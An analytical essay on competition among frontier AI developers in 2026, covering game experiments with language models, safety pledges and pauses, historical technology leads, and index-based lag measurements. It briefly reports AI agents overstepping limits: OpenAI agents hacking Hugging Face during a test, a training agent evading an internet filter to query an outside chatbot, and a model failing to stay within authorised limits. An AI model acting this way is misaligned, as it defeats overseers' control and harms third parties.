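Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Each model played two-company races against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 56% for the human players.

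The models' choices also depended on different things. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what Claude Sonnet 5 did next, as it was for people, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the companies. Instructions had a larger effect than any of these factors. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's boss from very cautious to very bold, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

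The experiment also included races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of companies. But the payoffs also changed with the number of companies, because all of them split 4 points each round in proportion to their speed, and each one that chose Safe lost 1 point. If two companies both choose Safe, each gains 1 point a round. If five do, each loses 0.2. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of extra rivals from the effect of a lower payoff for choosing Safe.

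When the prompt didn't describe the boss, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. When the prompt described a bold boss, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time as a leader and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because choosing Unsafe helps put companies in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

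It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small Qwen model answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got only 17% of the expected payoffs right. Pham and colleagues did not run that test on any of the seven models above. A sentence in the prompt can also turn a cautious model into a reckless one, so a model's choices are poor evidence of what a company would do.

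### Promises that depend on who is ahead

The companies' promises at least concern the real race. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a small non-profit and worried that companies might race to finish artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

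Under the clause, a trailing company would give up the race at the point when players in the experiment had the least to lose by gambling. The clause is also hard to enforce because it names no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely that rival is to succeed, so OpenAI would presumably decide both.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* and left the clause out. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a rival. That may be right in practice, but Altman didn't withdraw or mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. He wrote that he expected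 periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. This promise is looser than the Charter's because it doesn't specify a trigger or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

OpenAI had faced a milder version of the situation a few months earlier. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He postponed advertising and several new products so that people could work on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. So OpenAI sped up when a rival caught up with it, but postponing sources of revenue isn't evidence that it cut its safety work.

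Anthropic has openly made its caution depend on its lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, and earlier versions committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

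The condition might seldom be met. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 was worth less than two months of progress, so neither company had a significant lead if two months is too little to count as one.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also worried about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

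Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes Dario Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would work inside frontier developers with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked development, and the agreement would later extend to other countries, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that anything more would require coordination across the industry, so Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone.

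Fudenberg and Koh favour embedded evaluators to reveal a company's progress to its rivals. But Amodei's evaluators are to check safety practices and report incidents, which might tell rivals little about how fast the company is moving. Evaluators also have no power to stop a model they think is dangerous, as that decision stays with the company.

Altman and Musk backed the essay the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called the essay a step "towards the right path forward" with details still to work out. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*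 reports that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology.

Outlook India points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Amodei also wanted waivers from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to slow down together might be breaking it. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start on shared safety standards. He may be right about standards, but his reply does little to address the legal risk of agreeing to slow down.

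Waivers would need the government's help, and President Trump rejected the idea within days. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that he framed it as an advantage for China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Fear of China was already common among American companies and policymakers. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they expected the United States to lose the frontier to China if it slowed down alone, and that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do.

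### What the pauses cost

By the time the essay appeared, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August, though the Indian Express described it as still on hold in mid-September. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, that month's top-scoring model.

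Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Within five days OpenAI had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

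Any harm the August pause did to OpenAI would have been too small to detect. Two weeks of progress come to about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, so the loss may have been even smaller. Anthropic also suspended some of its own training at around the same time, so neither company could take full advantage of the other's pause.

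The September pause seems to have set OpenAI back more. OpenAI missed a planned release, and its main rival released new models soon afterwards. The pause also covered tool use, so it probably limited how much OpenAI could use its own best models for research. But the missed release may not be entirely due to the pause. GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, so OpenAI might have held it back even if training had continued.

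Three short pauses at two companies are too little evidence to show whether pausing makes a developer lose its position. Nobody knows how the companies would have ranked without the pauses, and new releases change the ranking every few weeks. The companies also chose what to pause and when, and would naturally prefer to stop the work they could most easily spare. A better test would be for one company to stop for much longer while its rivals carried on. Six months of lost progress would be about seven points on the index, which is large enough to have a reasonable chance of being detected.

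### Fear of falling behind, or a useful story

This record may show that companies take fewer precautions because they are afraid of falling behind. The best evidence is Anthropic's policy change in February, which made its willingness to pause depend on its lead. Some employees agree. Yeni Şafak reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September because he thought AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety. But a company's rank doesn't explain the pauses very well, because both companies stopped work after their systems had misbehaved, when the two were nearly level.

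Another reading is that talk of a race helps the companies whether or not it describes how they behave. A company that dislikes regulation can oppose it on patriotic grounds, by arguing that regulation, like a slowdown, might let China win. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that such talk could itself make cooperation on safety harder.

A company can also benefit from calling for the race to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. The company had had two profitable quarters in a row and had a stock-market listing coming up. David Sacks, a technology investor, also questioned Amodei's motives. An agreement between the leading companies to limit their speed might protect their position, especially if it came with an exemption from antitrust law.

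Karpf's argument depends on what winning means. Anthropic led in revenue, but nine days before the essay OpenAI had begun releasing a model with a higher overall score. A company that has just lost the technical lead has as much reason to want a slower race as one that is ahead in sales, so the timing is consistent with two selfish motives as well as the sincere one. Slowing frontier development would also help smaller developers catch up, unless the limits applied to them too. That makes it a strange way to suppress competition from them, though it might still suit the leaders in competing with one another.

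The readings are also compatible. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, which is why he doesn't want the companies to regulate themselves. A company could show that it meant to slow down by accepting a real loss of speed without waiting for its rivals. Embedded evaluators slowed Anthropic and OpenAI very little. The pauses slowed them more, but each followed failures that the company would have had to fix anyway.

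## How long earlier technical secrets and leads lasted

How much a developer gives up by pausing depends partly on how long its lead would have lasted anyway. Frontier developers have not been racing long enough to show how long their leads last, but economists have measured how quickly inventions spread in older industries, and historians have studied how the Soviet Union caught up with the American atomic bomb. Secrets and leads need to be measured separately, because a leader can lose its secret long before it loses its lead.

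### When rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

Much technical know-how spreads between firms without theft. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) describes how engineers get know-how their firm lacks. It is often too specialised to have been published, and working it out again is slow and expensive, so they ask the specialists most likely to know, who often work for a competitor.

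A rival that knows about a product still has to develop its own version. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product legally cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long, measured from the start of applied research to the first sale. For about half the products, though, imitation took either less than 40% of the original time or more than 100%. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the innovating firms estimated those figures.

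A follower's lag depends on when it starts as well as on how fast it works:

follower's lag = delay before it starts + its development time − the leader's development time

Suppose the leader takes four years to develop a product and the follower needs 70% of that, or 2.8 years. If the follower waits for the leader's launch, it reaches the market 2.8 years later. If it hears about the project 18 months in and starts immediately, it is less than four months behind. That is probably too optimistic, because a firm that starts before the launch has no finished product to take apart. Even if it needed the full four years, though, it would be only 18 months behind, so hearing about a rival's project early can shorten the delay more than copying the finished product does.

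Patents often did little to hold back imitators. Of the successful patented products in the sample, 60% had an imitation on the market within four years of launch. Firms thought the patent had delayed the first imitator by no more than a few months for about half of the patented innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

Followers can also be slow when nobody is keeping a secret. Mansfield studied a sample of important new techniques in American coal, steel, railways and brewing, and found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to adopt them. Published science spreads faster, but still takes years to have visible effects. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how quickly findings passed between American firms, and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for the same firms' technology. These lags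 are much longer than the year or so in Mansfield's survey, probably because a citation appears only after a firm has built on an idea and published the result.

### What firms rely on for protection

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of managers of American industrial research labs, which received 1,478 replies. Managers estimated the share of their lab's recent innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective, and they could count several kinds for the same innovation. The averages exclude the smallest firms.

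| Kind of protection | New products | New production processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time (being first) | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing capability | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy and lead time are almost equally effective at protecting products, but secrecy is clearly more effective for processes, which outsiders seldom see. About two-thirds of managers said one reason for not patenting an invention was that rivals could legally invent around the patent, and nearly half said the application would reveal too much.

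Secrecy had also become much more important. Cohen and colleagues could compare 33 industries with a similar survey from 1983, and the number in which secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products rose from none in 1983 to 24 in 1994. They could not explain the change, though one manufacturer of communications equipment told them that secrecy was cheap. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main kinds of protection, so its value seems to depend on more than the technology.

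Secrecy could protect half of all innovations even if the details usually leaked within about a year, because a year may be enough for a firm to win customers or begin work on the next version. The survey also measured how often secrecy worked, not how long it lasted, and managers could only report the leaks they knew about.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American lead lasted four years, but important secrets had leaked before the first test. In April and May 1945, Soviet intelligence officers were already discussing in cables what the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall had revealed about separating uranium.

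According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, as well as a tiny sample of enriched uranium and part of a bomb's trigger. The most valuable item was probably the design of the plutonium bomb.

The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. The Soviet Union would have struggled to build one because the Western Allies had set out to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, and enriching enough uranium from poor ore would have been slow and expensive. Poor ore was good enough to make plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs a much more complicated design, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. Two spies separately supplied that design. The Soviet project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the test failed, and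 the second copy reassured them that the first was not an American trick. The Soviets copied the design for their first bomb.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spying. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved it one to two years. The Soviet Union tested an improved bomb of its own design in 1951, which fits his estimate, though its designers had by then learned a good deal from building the copy. If Holloway is right, espionage shortened the American lead by between a fifth and a third, from five or six years to four.

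Much of the remaining time went to work that stolen documents could not replace, such as mining uranium, building reactors and producing plutonium. Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

The US bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made public that an atomic bomb could be built, but not how to design one. Five days later, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. It left out important details but revealed the scale of the effort and hinted at which methods might work. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers.

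General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, thought the most advanced technical details were the secrets worth keeping. His critics thought a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline. The historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were more right than wrong. Nobody can say how much time the public information would have saved by itself, because the Soviet Union used it together with stolen information.

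### A machine that rivals understand but can't build

The Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. A laser produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of drops of tin every second, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors directs it onto the silicon. Published patents and research papers explain the principles. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chip makers began large-scale production with the machines around 2019. Nikon and Canon, its main competitors in older chip-printing machines, both worked on the technology and gave up. ASML is still the only company that sells such machines.

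A rival would need more than a description because much of the know-how is experience in making very precise parts and getting them to work together. ASML's suppliers hold a lot of it, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Mansfield found milder cases of this. Imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation for about one in seven of the 48 products he studied, often because the innovator had know-how from related work that its patents did not reveal.

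ASML is protected by more than its know-how. A newcomer would have to spend billions to compete for the few chip makers that buy such machines. Export controls also prevent Chinese companies from buying a machine and taking it apart.

### The search for three-year leads

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo used historical cases to argue that one AI project might come to dominate even if progress was gradual. While preparing a follow-up, he asked for examples of companies or research projects that were at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors. He wasn't much interested in niche technologies that nobody else wanted to pursue.

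One reply suggested Google's search engine, which its small rival DuckDuckGo had failed to match in more than a decade. Another suggested Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which developed the Ethernet network and the computer desktop in the 1970s and early 1980s. Xerox could afford to give each researcher a computer when few others could, but lost this advantage once manufacturers mass-produced personal computers. A third reply claimed that a handful of specialists in computational topology, who had published almost nothing, were more than ten years ahead, which outsiders can't easily check.

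The replies also included NASA's lead in sending people to the Moon, with the warning that a project may be far ahead because others have stopped wanting to do the same thing. DuckDuckGo wanted to compete with Google but had far less money. None of these examples clearly shows a three-year lead over a determined rival with similar resources. The American lead in the atomic bomb comes closer. The Soviet Union badly wanted to catch up, but it had just fought a ruinous war and was short of good uranium.

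A list like this can't show how common long leads are, because Kokotajlo asked only for long ones, so it leaves out the many cases in which a competitor caught up after six months. People also remember famous companies more easily than obscure ones, and the best-kept secrets would not appear on the list.

Mansfield's sample is a better guide to how often long leads occur because he chose the products more or less at random. Two in five of the successful patented products had no imitator after four years, so long periods without a direct copy were fairly common. But he counted copies of single products, and a company can lose its overall lead to a rival that sells something different and better. Some of the products may also have had no imitator because nobody thought them worth copying. Three-year leads over well-funded rivals therefore probably occur in fewer than two in five cases.

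### Which of these conditions AI shares

AI developers depend on scarce equipment, as the bomb builders did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen algorithms would make little difference if existing techniques can produce transformative AI with just larger models and more computing power. But scarcity protected the United States less than it had hoped, because the plutonium design helped the Soviet Union work around its shortage of good ore. A training method that needed fewer chips might similarly help a developer with little compute.

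Some AI know-how is also hard to write down. Researchers have to judge which experiments are promising and which data to train on, and they learn this partly by working with more experienced people. A spy would find that judgement hard to steal, but a rival can hire a researcher who has it, and one researcher is much easier to move than ASML's network of suppliers.

In Cohen and colleagues' survey, secrecy was the most effective way to protect production processes. Training methods are similar because customers see a model's answers but not how the developer trained it. Even if the method stays secret, though, a rival can still use those answers to train its own model, which is called distillation.

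AI differs from the cases of long leads mainly because competition is stronger and development is faster. Several rich companies want to build the same thing, so a leader can't assume that no one will try to catch up. They also develop models in months, whereas building reactors or perfecting ASML's machines took years. If a leader spends a year on a new model, and a follower starts on the day of release and needs 70% of that time, the follower will be a little over eight months behind. The 70% figure comes from drugs, chemicals, electronics and machinery, and may be wrong for AI. But for the lead to last three years, the follower would have to take three times as long as the leader did.

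## Measurements of how long leads last and how far followers trail

A three-year lead over rich and determined rivals seems to be rare in any industry, and no released AI model has led for nearly that long. The longest any model has stayed ahead is about a year, and most leading models have stayed ahead for a couple of months, though a company can lead for much longer than any of its models.

### Reading a lag from the Epoch Capabilities Index

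Most of the measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers can't compare old and new models by averaging their test results, because tests go out of date. A test that was hard in 2023 may be one on which every model now gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI gets around this by assuming that a model's result depends on how its capability compares with the difficulty of the test:

expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

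S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. An old model and a new one may have few tests in common, but they can be compared through models released in between.

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models come in. Some results come from the developers, who may report only favorable ones, so Epoch AI also uses its own test results and those from independent leaderboards.

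A model's lag can be read from the index in three defensible ways, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.7 in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026. The most recent record-setting model it beat was OpenAI's o1-mini, then 130 days old, which puts R1 about four months behind. The first record it failed to reach was that of OpenAI's o1, then 34 days old, which puts it about one month behind. R1 also scored 3 points below o1, a gap of about two and a half months at the average rate of 14 points a year. Published lags often don't make clear which kind they are.

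### Short leads for models, a long one for OpenAI

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

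Those figures count models. In the September data, 17 models set a new record after GPT-4, but in eight of those cases OpenAI was replacing a model of its own. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times. A tenth change came on 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Adding up the days between record-setting releases gives this history:

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days |
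|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
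| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 86 |

OpenAI led on 1,020 of these 1,269 days, or 80%. Anthropic led on 17% and Google on 3%. GPT-4's long run accounts for much of OpenAI's total, but even without it, OpenAI led on 73% of the remaining days. OpenAI regained the lead each time a rival took it.

OpenAI's share up to the end of June 2026 was 85%, or 86% in a slightly earlier edition of the index. The difference comes from a near-tie between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June. That month ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Fable 5 led by 161 points to 160. In the edition that Epoch AI published with its finding about GPT-4, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 led again, by 0.8 points. If GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model, OpenAI's share of the whole period rises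 to 87%.

A second index, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), also showed Anthropic leading in the summer. It ranked Anthropic's Fable 5 first from the model's release until at least mid-July, though the lead shrank from four points to one in that time.

Several of OpenAI's high scores belong to its most expensive models, the "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. If we count only its ordinary models, OpenAI still led on exactly the same days.

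OpenAI was not always far ahead. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models were only 1.2 points apart, well within the margin of error. A bigger lead can also disappear quickly. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April, it was 5.8 points ahead of the best model from any other company, which is five months of progress at the average rate. Anthropic's Fable 5 caught up in less than seven weeks. It was presumably well advanced when GPT-5.5 Pro appeared, but the index covers only released models, so it doesn't measure what either company had in-house.

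Rivals matched each of OpenAI's advances, usually within months, but OpenAI kept regaining the lead. This is some evidence against the claim that replication decides who leads, because if matching advances were all that mattered, the lead should have moved around more evenly. OpenAI may have had more compute or better private know-how, or it may simply have released models more often. We can't tell from the count of days which of these explains the pattern.

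### Open and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models were on average three months and about 7 points behind the frontier in the period to October 2025. For the period since January 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and 8 points.

Chinese models trailed American ones by more than open models trailed closed ones. Epoch AI reported an average lag of seven months from 2023 onwards, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the frontier in that time was American. Most of the best open models are now Chinese, but the two averages differ partly because the one for China includes its slow start, and partly because the best open model in 2024 was often American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out only ten weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored about the same.

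Some developers outside China also trail the frontier by about half a year. On 1 September 2026 the best model from China's Moonshot scored 157.3, compared with 157.1 for Google's, 156.4 for Alibaba's, 156.2 for xAI's and 155.2 for Meta's, though Google's came from its smaller and cheaper Flash line. The frontier had passed all of these scores about six or seven months earlier. France's Mistral was about 20 months behind. Three of the richest technology companies in the world were therefore no closer to the frontier than Moonshot, which is hard to explain if compute alone determines a developer's position.

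The lag on particular tasks can differ from the overall lag, but in cybersecurity the two are close. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones there, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). This lag matters more than most because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

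### Why 8 points is not four months

Epoch AI's two figures for open models in 2026 don't seem to agree. Eight points is between six and seven months of progress, whether the rate is 14 points a year or the 15 that Epoch AI obtained from a different fit.

The points figure appears to be an average over days. In the scores Epoch AI published with its finding, the gap between the best open and closed models averages about 8 points over every day from January to late May. When a new closed model takes the lead, the gap widens that day by the model's full improvement over the previous best.

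A lag in months depends on when particular models came out, and the frontier advances unevenly. The record rose only from 150.0 to 150.3 between August and mid-November 2025, then by 11 points in the five months to late April, nearly twice the average speed. At that speed, the record rises 8 points in less than four months.

The pause also made open models look more up to date than they were. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.0, just above the level at which the frontier had paused. The earliest record above its score was Gemini 3 Pro's, set five months before K2.6 came out. If the frontier had risen in a straight line, it would have passed 151 about seven and a half months before K2.6's release.

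The table uses the September data to give the different readings for some of the leading open models.

| Open model | Released | Months since the last record it beat | Months since the first record it missed | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
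| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

All four of the 2026 models were more than four months behind on either count, so Epoch AI's average is best treated as the low end of the range. The measured lags are also very sensitive to small revisions in scores. When Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026, it scored 149.9, and the first record it fell short of was GPT-5's, set eight months earlier. Epoch AI later revised the score to 150.9, and the first record it fell short of became Gemini 3 Pro's, set less than five months earlier. The revision was far smaller than the uncertainty in the score, but it cut the lag by more than three months.

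### Public and private tests

A bigger worry is that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to benchmarks. If this tuning matters much, open models should look weaker on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see.

One way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to count the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given benchmark score. In spring 2026, this method gave a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

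Tuning may not account for all of this large difference. People who run private benchmarks often test open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developers, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower a model's score. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. The private group contained all of the benchmarks for general reasoning, where open models lag most, so subject matter could explain some of the difference. OpenAI also had access to part of one private benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, which might have helped its models reach each score earlier.

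Most of these problems exaggerate the lag on private benchmarks, so 8 to 10 months is probably too long. But the estimate from public benchmarks is probably too short, and the ECI combines both kinds of test. Six or seven months seems a fair middle estimate for the open models of early 2026, and the 8-point gap implies the same lag at the average rate of progress.

Benchmarks of either kind may miss what matters to customers. Companies with many business users see which tasks their models fail at and can train on similar ones. That should make the gap larger in real work than in tests, though nobody has measured this difference well.

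### A gap that opens and closes

An average lag could also hide a regular cycle. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap opens when a frontier developer discovers something important, closes as others work out what it did and copy it, and opens again with the next discovery. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era.

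In the first era, the main way to improve a model was to make it bigger. Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9 on a composite of four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the second era, an updated version of R1 matched the first reasoning models in eight and a half months. The third era is that of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Kimi K2.6 passed the first model of that era, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era.

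Three cases are very few for a trend, and the third depends on Cloutier and colleagues' choice of Opus 4.5 as the starting point. They chose it because experts generally date the era of agents from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the researchers' own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time would have fallen by less than a third.

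Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the best current model, because better models have come out by then. When the updated R1 came out in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had been available for six weeks and was 5 points ahead of it on the ECI. Frontier developers have also sped up, with OpenAI and Anthropic together releasing a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with 120 days in the second and 213 in the first. An open developer can therefore match a given model sooner than before and still be just as far behind the best one.

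The ECI is better evidence for the cycles themselves. In the summer of 2024 the best open model was 1 point behind the frontier. By December, when the full version of o1 came out, the gap was more than 11 points, and R1 cut it to 3 a month later. The gap grew again from 4 points in early November 2025 to 11 in June 2026, before Kimi K3 reduced it to 5 in July.

The first of these swings fits the account well, since o1 used a new method that others soon copied. The second fits less well, because Opus 4.5 didn't set a record on the ECI, and the gap widened over a series of releases by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with no obvious single discovery behind it. Leaders can also pull away for a while because their next models happen to come out first.

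Cloutier and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with their own scores. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

### Three per cent in October, nine months in November

Whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is closing became a political question in 2026, and published estimates of it changed a lot within a few weeks. Bloomberg Intelligence compares the best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, a public leaderboard. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored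 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

A 3% difference in score does not mean a 3% difference in ability, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast LiveBench scores rise. Differences in score also shrink as scores approach 100. The DeepSeek model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and the Anthropic model 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14% larger. The comparison also uses only the top model from each country, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

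Other measures did not match Bloomberg Intelligence's trend at the time. In June, when Bloomberg's gap reached 6%, the best Chinese model on the ECI was 9 points behind Fable 5, or more than seven months of progress at the average rate. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, although commentators keep describing China as catching up.

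By November the news had reversed, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months. It attributed this to tighter American controls on chips and stronger protection against distillation. The article's three estimates differ in quality.

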